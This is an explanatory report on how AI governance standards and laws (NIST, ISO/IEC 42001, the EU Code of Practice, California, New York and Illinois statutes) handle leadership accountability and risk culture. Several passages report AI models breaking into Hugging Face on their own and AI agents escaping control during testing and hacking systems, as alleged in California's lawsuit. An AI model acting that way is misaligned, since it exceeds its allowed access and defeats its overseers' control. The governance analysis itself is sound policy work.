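# Leadership accountability and risk culture requirements in AI governance standards and law

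## Leadership tone, risk culture and the rules that mention them

Tone at the top is the attitude to risk and honesty that an organisation's leaders show by what they say, reward and tolerate. Auditors use the phrase to explain why companies with good written rules still commit fraud. Financial regulators later took up a broader idea, risk culture, meaning the shared habits and attitudes that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. Both ideas now appear in the rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Those rules call for varying combinations of named leaders who are accountable for risk, a culture in which people take risk seriously, and ways for staff to report danger without punishment.

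Six instruments matter most here. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is voluntary for companies to sign. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier AI, the most capable models. There is no penalty for ignoring the NIST framework, but each repeat breach of the New York or Illinois act can carry a penalty of $3 million.

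### From auditing to statute

*Tone at the Top, History and COSO*, a piece from the US legal training provider PLI, describes a telecom company whose chief executive's one message to staff was to make the numbers no matter what. The result was one of the largest financial reporting frauds ever, designed to escape the auditors. In such a company, accountants can make false entries without being ordered to, because they see who gets promoted after a good quarter and what happens to colleagues who bring bad news, and they learn from this which rules matter.

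The Treadway Commission (1987), a private US body that accounting associations set up to study fraudulent financial reporting, centred its advice on this observation. In a passage reprinted in CCB Journal's *Tone At The Top*, the commission called management's tone "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process". It added that fraud is more likely where that tone is lax, however impressive the rulebook. The commission drew its account of causes from cases that the US securities regulator had brought. It could not quantify the fraud, so its ranking of tone above everything else is a judgement based on experience, not a measurement.

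It recommended that top management identify what could lead to fraud in its company, maintain controls that would prevent or catch it, and enforce a written code of conduct. Every public company should have an audit committee (a board committee on financial reporting) made up entirely of independent directors. Management should state in the annual report that it takes responsibility for the accounts, and give its opinion on whether the internal controls work. Fewer than a third of the 49 recommendations needed new law or regulation.

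The commission then disbanded, but its sponsors carried on as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) and in 1992 published a framework for internal control. In the framework, all other controls rest on the "control environment", which consists of an organization's standards, processes and structures. COSO says the board and senior management set the tone at the top, and managers further down reinforce it. A company can have two signatures on every payment and still have a poor control environment if everyone knows the second person signs without looking.

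Most companies were free to ignore this advice, and some did. Financier Worldwide's *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations returns to its fraud roots* notes that some of the Treadway recommendations got serious attention only after the large accounting frauds of 2000 to 2002. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which turned parts of the tone at the top into personal duties. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify, for each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about any significant weakness. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The act also requires audit committees to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including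 a confidential and anonymous route for employees.

Executive certification and the complaint channel are the closest precedents for current AI rules on leaders and reporting systems. The recommendation became law only after fifteen years and a series of corporate collapses.

### Risk culture in banking

The 2008 financial crisis shifted the discussion from honest accounts to sensible risk-taking. The Financial Stability Board (2014), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, stated that weak risk culture was a root cause of the crisis. Its draft from five months earlier, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), had said only that weak risk culture was "often considered" a root cause.

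The Board took its definition of risk culture from a 2009 report by the Institute of International Finance, the banking industry's own association. The report defines risk culture as the "norms of behaviour for individuals and groups" that determine an organisation's "collective ability to identify and understand, openly discuss and act on" its present and future risk. Because this ability is collective, a bank whose staff are individually prudent but never discuss their concerns with each other would not meet the definition.

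The guidance gives supervisors four groups of indicators:

- **Tone from the top.** Directors and senior managers behave as they ask others to behave. Signs of this include how quickly management fixes problems that auditors raise, and whether the firm has ways to lessen the influence of dominant personalities.
- **Accountability.** Employees at every level understand the firm's approach to risk and know that they answer for the risks they take.
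- **Communication and challenge.** People can question a decision before the firm makes it, and managers welcome a range of views.
- **Incentives.** Pay, promotion and talent management reward the handling of risk that the firm professes to want.

The Board wanted supervisors to read these together because any one of them is misleading on its own. It also thought the right tone at the top was necessary but "far from sufficient", because most employees take their cue from their direct manager. It was therefore also interested in the tone "in the middle".

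The guidance closely resembles the Code. The draft guidance had a heading for "effective challenge", which became "effective communication and challenge" in the final version, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014). The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture start with tone from the top, followed by "clear communication and challenge" of decisions, and then incentives. Accountability is missing from that list only because the Code covers it in a separate measure on responsibilities. The Code's drafters very probably consulted the banking guidance.

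The Code makes two changes to the Financial Stability Board's approach. The Board wrote for supervisors, who visit a large bank throughout the year and can talk to its staff and read its papers, while the Code is addressed to the companies themselves. The Code also commits its signatories to promoting a "healthy" culture, although the Board's draft expressly declined to define a "good" or "bad" one.

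### The three lines model

Banks and insurers usually divide the work of managing risk among three groups, known as the three lines (formerly "three lines of defence"). The first line is the people who run the risky activity and are therefore responsible for its risks, such as traders at a bank or the researchers and product managers who train and release a model at an AI company. The second line, typically led by a chief risk officer, sets the method for assessing risk, monitors the first line and objects when necessary. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

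Suppose an AI company wants to release a model that may help people make biological weapons. The product team tests the model and proposes safeguards. A risk team outside the product organisation checks whether the tests were hard enough and whether the results meet the company's own limits. Months later, an internal auditor asks whether the risk team carried out that check or approved the release because the launch date was fixed. The arrangement depends on each group being independent of those it checks. If the head of product also runs the risk team, the two teams are no longer separate lines of defence.

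NIST's companion guidance, which myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1* reproduces, describes "three (or more)" lines of defence as a practice in some industries. The Code goes much further by requiring companies to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the relevant commitment, lists these as risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The first three correspond to the three lines, and oversight belongs to the board or a similar body above them.

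### What legal force each instrument has

| Instrument | Date | Who it covers | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023; revision in progress | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Nobody | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI and wants a certificate | Certification bodies | Loss of the certificate |
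| The Code, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Amended March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers active in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
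| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, main duties from 2028 | Mainly large frontier developers | Independent auditors and the state Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions, one of which, GOVERN, covers policy, accountability and culture. Under GOVERN, NIST writes that senior leadership "sets the tone for risk management". The framework is voluntary, and users may choose only some of its outcomes. NIST also warns against treating the suggested actions as a checklist. According to a notice above the text, version 1.0 is under revision, so the wording on culture may change.

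ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but an outside certification body can audit a company against it. The auditor looks for evidence that the company has the policies, roles and reviews the standard requires, and returns for regular surveillance audits. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model.

**The Code and the AI Act.** Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance with the EU AI Act by other means. The Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the large-scale risk specific to such models. A signatory that neglects its risk culture therefore breaks a voluntary commitment, but risks a fine only if the neglect also breaches the Act.

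The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with leadership and culture. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The figure of more than 180 signatories that circulated in the summer of 2026 is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

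The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Gao (2026) sets out article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

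It is unclear whether the Office can use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A regulator that has to rely on such posts will have difficulty finding out whether staff at AI companies feel able to speak up.

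The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the laws list. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a model.

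New York's law was originally stricter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, reports that the March 2026 amendments removed an annual independent audit, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and a section protecting employees. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The state gained a regulator that can write further rules, located in the department that already supervises banks and insurers.

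Illinois brought back the audit requirement and is the only one of the three states to require routine outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that, from 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large frontier developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance every year. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions.

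The fines are small relative to the size of the companies. California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum rises with turnover.

**Federal policy.** Federal law could still override all three state laws. The White House has urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Cooley points out that the state laws stand until Congress or a court acts. The administration prefers self-regulation. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built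 on independent audits and "robust internal controls", both of which were also concerns of the Treadway Commission. "Morally binding" means that no court can enforce the commitment, but it does set deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

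## How the rules make leaders answerable for AI risk

The six instruments differ in how precisely they define a leader's responsibility for AI risk. NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 let each organisation decide who is responsible. The Code describes four responsibilities and the kind of person who should hold each. The state laws mostly require a company to publish the arrangement it has chosen and follow it.

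### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST covers accountability in GOVERN 2, which has three parts. Under GOVERN 2.1, the organisation documents roles and lines of communication for AI risk and makes them clear to everyone in it. Under GOVERN 2.2, staff and partners receive training for their duties. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment".

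NIST states all of these as outcomes and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve them. It does not name a specific post or explain what taking responsibility involves. A chief executive could claim to meet GOVERN 2.3 either by personally approving every release or by signing a yearly statement that the company takes AI risk seriously.

GOVERN 2.1 is easier to check than GOVERN 2.3. A reviewer could ask ten engineers who decides whether a model that failed a safety test may ship, and compare their answers with what the organisation has documented. The best evidence for GOVERN 2.3 would be a record of decisions. NIST expects an organisation to make an initial go/no-go decision once it understands a system's context and risks, and the organisation could record which executive made it. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not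 the system's front-line developers. It does not specify whom the internal experts should report to, so they may all work for the executive who wants the release.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because an organisation must meet every clause to be certified. Clause 5 is addressed to "top management", the person or group directing the organisation at the highest level.

- **Clause 5.1** requires top management to demonstrate leadership and commitment. It must, for example, set AI objectives that fit the organisation's strategy, build the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes and provide the resources.
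- **Clause 5.2** requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Staff must know of the policy, and it must exist in writing.
- **Clause 5.3** requires top management to assign roles and tell people about them. Someone must ensure that the management system conforms to the standard, and someone must report to top management on how well it performs.

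One person may do both jobs in clause 5.3. The clause does not specify a title or rank, or bar that person from also running product development. However, the standard requires impartiality in its separate clause on internal audit.

A certification auditor will typically ask for the approved policy, role descriptions, budget and minutes of management reviews, and will interview senior managers. An executive who cannot explain a policy they signed makes a poor impression. This evidence is useful for detecting a management system that exists only on paper. It is much less useful for judging whether the same executives would hold back a profitable model, which is the most important question at a frontier AI company.

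### The Code's four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at all levels of the company and to allocating four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work. Assurance means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, grounds to believe that the whole arrangement is adequate.

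Companies divide these responsibilities among five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or an independent council), the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as outside auditors. The last two are included only "if available". The Code defines the "management body" by what it does, because company law differs between countries. For example, a German company has separate management and supervisory boards, while a US company usually has a single board.

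A company could meet such a broad measure in many ways, so the Code adds a safe harbour. A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions, as appropriate for the risks of its models. Three of the conditions are lighter for small and mid-sized firms.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Lighter terms for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body | One board member may hold it |
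| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive, with no express ban on running research or product too |
| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent behind them and outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the company's processes |

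The lighter terms will probably matter to very few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk obligations.

The conditions for owning a risk and for monitoring it are deliberately opposed. The head of research should own the risk because they control what creates it, including which models the company trains, how long it tests them and when it calls them finished. The executive who monitors the risk must be someone else, for the same reason that the three lines model separates its first two lines. A head of research who also monitored risk would have to decide whether to delay their own project for more tests, and no other executive would be responsible for objecting. A separate chief risk officer may still make the wrong decision, but has no project of their own at stake in the launch.

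The separation is limited because the Code divides duties between executives without saying whom the monitoring executive reports to. In most companies, the head of research and the chief risk officer will answer to the same chief executive, who wants to release the product and can overrule either.

A lab with 2,000 employees might have a head of research who is also its chief risk officer. Its board has a risk committee, and the head of internal audit reports to that committee each quarter. The lab would meet the Code's conditions on oversight and assurance. It would also meet the condition on ownership, because the head of research is the kind of executive who should own the risk under the Code. It would fail the condition on support and monitoring, because the only executive who monitors risk also runs research.

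The lab then loses the presumption, which is less serious than a breach. It could still argue to the AI Office that its responsibilities are clear and suit its structure, but it would have to make that case itself.

The solution is to give the monitoring role to another executive who runs neither research nor product, and to keep the head of research as owner of the risk. The general counsel would qualify, but not a chief operating officer who runs the product teams. A deputy of the head of research would not qualify either, because under the Code, the role belongs to a member of the executive management. Hiring an outside evaluator would strengthen assurance but leave the monitoring role unfilled.

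Anthropic, which has signed the Code, once had an arrangement similar to this example. In October 2024, before the Code existed, the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its safety framework. At the time, the framework gave the officer a say in decisions to train and release models and required the officer to tell the board about serious breaches. Anthropic has revised the framework several times since.

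Whether the 2024 arrangement would have met the Code's condition depends on what the chief science officer does. If he directs the research that produces new models, he cannot be the independent monitor. But the Code calls for "at least one" such executive, so a company can keep a senior scientist in charge of its framework and make someone else the monitor.

Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of suitable resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. Without this requirement, a company could satisfy Measure 8.1 with a chief risk officer who had no staff. The European Commission lists these resources as people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, and under the Code's glossary such a list is a minimum. An AI company's risk team needs computing power because it has to run a model many times to find out what it can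 do, and it competes for chips with the researchers training the next model.

The Code doesn't specify how much a team should have in resources, so the AI Office would have to judge whether they suit the risk. It can draw on each signatory's safety framework, which it receives and which must describe how the company has allocated responsibility. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and be able to show them on request. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

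### State laws: publish an arrangement and keep to it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and to describe in it the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The act does not require a chief risk officer, a board committee or any named person. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a developer states in its framework that it follows NIST's GOVERN 2.3, California can enforce that otherwise voluntary outcome.

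The act penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These assessments matter for accountability because some of the worst incidents so far have happened in testing, before release.

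An awkward side effect of enforcing a company's own words is that the more precisely it describes who is responsible, the more legal risk it takes on. A developer that writes "the chief risk officer approves every release in writing" breaks the law the first time it releases a model without that signature, but it could hardly break a promise that "senior leaders review significant releases."

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and a dozen contributors, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. It describes the act as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess.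 One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the government and the companies now both employ people who helped to write the report.

New York came close to requiring developers to name responsible individuals. Under the act's first text, signed in December 2025, a developer's safety protocol had to designate senior compliance personnel. The March 2026 amendment replaced the protocol with a framework modeled on California's SB 53, and Cooley explains that the legislature copied the item on internal governance from that law. A developer must still file a disclosure statement at least every two years that lists certain beneficial owners and designated points of contact. A point of contact handles correspondence with the regulator but isn't, in that role, accountable for decisions to release a model. The new regulator may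 consider further reporting requirements, so it might still require companies to say who is in charge.

Illinois also asks for points of contact, and it adds an annual outside audit of the developer's compliance with the act and the internal controls behind it. The audits are due from January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must publish it within 30 days and keep it for the life of the model plus five years.

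The audit's review of internal controls is the part most likely to examine what individual leaders did. If a framework gives the chief risk officer a veto over releases, an auditor can check whether there is a decision from the officer for each of the year's releases. If nobody has a veto, the auditor has much less to test. The developer also hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, and the accounting frauds of 2000 to 2002 showed that this arrangement can fail badly.

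### Whether executives are personally exposed

All the fines under these state laws and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models fall on the company. An executive who pushes through a dangerous release may cost shareholders money without paying anything personally. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, executives can go to prison for false certification. On this view, the AI rules use the language of personal accountability but lack the personal penalties that would deter executives.

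California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, supports the objection. The defendants are two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, although Attorney General Rob Bonta said that new technology does not put "the people behind it" above the law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In its complaint, the state blames an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

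Defenders of named roles can answer that such roles make blame traceable, and the same lawsuit shows why this would be useful. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 in public. If one executive were responsible for monitoring such risks, investigators could ask that person how many incidents they had counted, whom they told and who chose the public figure. Without such a person, the state has to reconstruct the answers from company papers. The state also alleges that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

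Since 2016, senior managers at UK banks have each had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager personally when something goes wrong in an area the statement covers. The Code has something like the written statement but no personal fines, which the AI rules would need to add to make leaders answerable in the same way.

The objection is right about the law as it stands, and traceability partly answers it. A board can dismiss the executive recorded as making a bad decision, and a court may find it easier to establish what the company knew. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to share staff's internal disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it hard for those leaders to claim ignorance. But a record of who decided what is useful only to people who can read it. The AI Office can demand one, whereas the public in California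 sees only what the company publishes. Named roles can also expose the wrong person to blame, because a chief risk officer who objected is easier to identify than a chief executive who overruled the objection in an unrecorded conversation.

California's newest proposals do not appear to change this. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker and Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, aimed mainly at AI systems that build their own successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly figures on how much computing power they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities, and that independent evaluators would check those figures. The Office of Emergency Services could also require developers to use a set percentage of their computing power to reduce risk, according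 to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). That would set a figure that Measure 8.2 leaves to each company's management. Neither article mentions any duty for individual officers or directors.

Other Californian measures also rely on outsiders. In September the state created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Another bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

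## How the rules describe and check risk culture

A chief risk officer can act only on problems that someone is willing to report. Most instruments that cover named leaders therefore cover culture too, but how much they require varies widely. NIST treats a risk-aware culture as an outcome to work towards, ISO/IEC 42001 mentions culture in an explanatory note to its leadership clause, and the Code commits signatories to promoting it. The state laws let developers decide what to say about culture in their safety frameworks.

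### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Under GOVERN 4, an organisation's teams are "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". NIST divides this into three outcomes:

- **GOVERN 4.1.** Policies and practices foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI.
- **GOVERN 4.2.** Teams document the risks and potential impacts of the AI they work with, and communicate about the impacts more broadly.
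- **GOVERN 4.3.** The organisation's practices make it possible to test AI, identify incidents and share information.

A reviewer can check GOVERN 4.2 and 4.3 against records such as risk assessments and incident logs. GOVERN 4.1 is about how people think, but an organisation could claim to meet it by having suitable policies, even if nobody's thinking changes. NIST's sentence about senior leadership setting the tone is in the introduction to GOVERN, not among its outcomes.

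NIST's companion Playbook suggests five actions for GOVERN 4.1, which myctrl.tools reproduces. They include involving legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of the design process, and protecting insiders who report serious problems. The most specific is to promote "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them. The term also appears in the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on banks' risk models, which the Playbook cites.

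Each of the five actions is to establish a policy or a protection. None involves checking whether staff follow the policies, although one of the Playbook's documentation questions is whether information-sharing practices are "widely followed".

Culture has a weaker place in ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 5.1 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), lists eight ways in which top management must demonstrate leadership, and promoting a culture is not one of them. A note under the list states that modelling a responsible culture "can be an important demonstration of commitment and leadership". ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibilities, and their notes may not contain requirements. A nonconformity, the finding that puts a certificate at risk, is defined as a failure to fulfil a requirement, so an auditor cannot record one under clause 5.1 merely because top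 management has ignored culture.

An auditor can enforce some duties related to risk culture. For example, top management must communicate the importance of effective AI management, and a chief executive who has never mentioned it to staff has not met this requirement. But if engineers say in interviews that reporting a safety problem would damage their careers, the auditor would have to link this to another requirement before the company had to fix it.

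### The Code's seven indicators

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, similarly requires states and service providers to promote a positive safety culture.

The European Commission's Code gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture but does not define the term. Some concern documents, and others concern behaviour or staff opinion.

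| Indicator | What it mainly measures | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Behaviour | Recordings of staff meetings, interviews with staff |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions on systemic risk | Behaviour | Minutes that record objections and the response |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Documents and behaviour | Bonus rules, reporting lines, actual promotions |
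| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Staff opinion | Survey questions, response rates, results by team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Behaviour | An anonymised log of reports and outcomes |
| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Documents | The policy and the annual notice |
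| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risk | Behaviour | Later pay, appraisals and departures of those people |

Documents are the easiest evidence to produce and to check. A company can write and publish a whistleblower policy in a week. Retaliation is much harder to establish, because the Code's definition includes negative evaluations and hostile work environments as well as dismissal, and a manager can usually give another reason for a negative evaluation.

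The seven indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory does not breach the Code just by lacking one of them. A signatory without a staff survey, for example, could point to meeting minutes that record many objections and a reporting channel that staff use often. Meeting all seven does not guarantee compliance either, because Measure 8.3 has no safe harbour like the one in Measure 8.1.

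Signatories must cover culture in the records they keep for the AI Office, because the Code's glossary counts the culture commitment as a form of risk mitigation. But if a survey found that a third of a company's safety staff were afraid to speak up, the public might never hear of it.

In California, a large developer can choose whether to promise an annual staff survey in its safety framework, but it must carry out the survey if it makes that promise.

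### How non-retaliation became an example

The Code's provisions on risk culture gained legal weight during drafting, while those on whistleblower protection lost it. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by rewarding cautious behaviour. It had a separate commitment on whistleblowing, with potential performance indicators under which a company would have documented the AI-related reports it received by type of concern and recorded how long it took to respond and to act.

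The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made risk culture part of a commitment and kept non-retaliation as a separate one. Signatories would commit not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risk, and to tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed. By then, the drafters had removed all the performance indicators and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version.

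In the final Code of July 2025, non-retaliation is only one of the seven examples under Measure 8.3. The wording is broader than the third draft's in one respect, because it protects anyone with information from work-related activities, not only workers. But if a signatory dismissed an employee for contacting the AI Office, it would have broken an explicit commitment under the third draft, whereas under the final Code the AI Office would have to argue that the dismissal showed a failure to promote a healthy culture. That should be easy in a blatant case, but much harder if the company had good survey results and could plausibly attribute the dismissal to the employee's performance. EU whistleblower law applies separately, and the Code does not change it.

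Removing the performance indicators also made risk culture harder to check. With response times from every signatory, the AI Office could have compared companies and noticed one that took six months to answer a report. The final Code says only that staff should "actively" use the channels and that companies should act on reports "appropriately".

### What an unused reporting channel means

A hypothetical AI company with 2,000 employees publishes a clear whistleblower policy, reminds staff of it every year and runs an anonymous reporting channel. Nobody uses the channel in its first full year. The company meets the indicator on its policy but not the one on active use, and the AI Office asks why.

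The company replies that its staff don't need the channel because they raise concerns with their managers, in release reviews and on internal message boards, and problems get fixed before anyone has to report them anonymously. The number of reports could also be zero because staff don't trust the channel to be anonymous, expect the company to ignore them, or deleted the January email without reading it.

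Other evidence can help show whether the company or the critic is right. If release reviews and incident logs contain plenty of objections from junior staff, the company's account becomes more credible. If they contain none, the critic is probably right, because it is hard to believe that 2,000 people working on frontier models had no serious worries in a year. An anonymous survey can then show whether staff know about the channel and would use it.

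The survey's company-wide average can also hide a problem in a small team. Suppose only half of the 40 people who test models for dangerous abilities say they are comfortable raising concerns, compared with 95% of other staff. The company-wide figure could still be 94%. Measure 8.3 focuses particularly on the people responsible for systemic risk, so the testers' answers matter far more than the average. But people in such a small team may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

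Hospitals face the same difficulty. Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2025), written for health services in Victoria, Australia, combines surveys of staff attitudes with workforce data. An AI company could similarly compare its survey results with resignations from its safety teams.

### What companies' safety frameworks contain

The most detailed public comparison of AI companies on these points comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates their risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored better than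 phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 18% overall and 20% for governance. A company that copied the best governance commitment from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 75%, so companies had plenty of examples to follow.

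| Governance criterion | Typical result | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk culture | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or lower | NVIDIA, 75% |
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 companies at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
| Management risk committee | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Ability to challenge management | 7 of 12 companies at 10% or lower | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |

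The risk culture category covers tone from the top, awareness of risk and whether staff can speak up. NVIDIA did best because its framework builds attention to risk into daily work, although its overall score was only 16%. Anthropic and xAI each received 50% for risk culture. G42 scored high for its risk committee, but the researchers disclose a conflict of interest because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

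OpenAI's framework shows that a company can have a formal structure without an effective way to challenge management. The framework scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. But it scored only 50% for the ability to challenge management, partly because the leaders can make decisions without involving the group.

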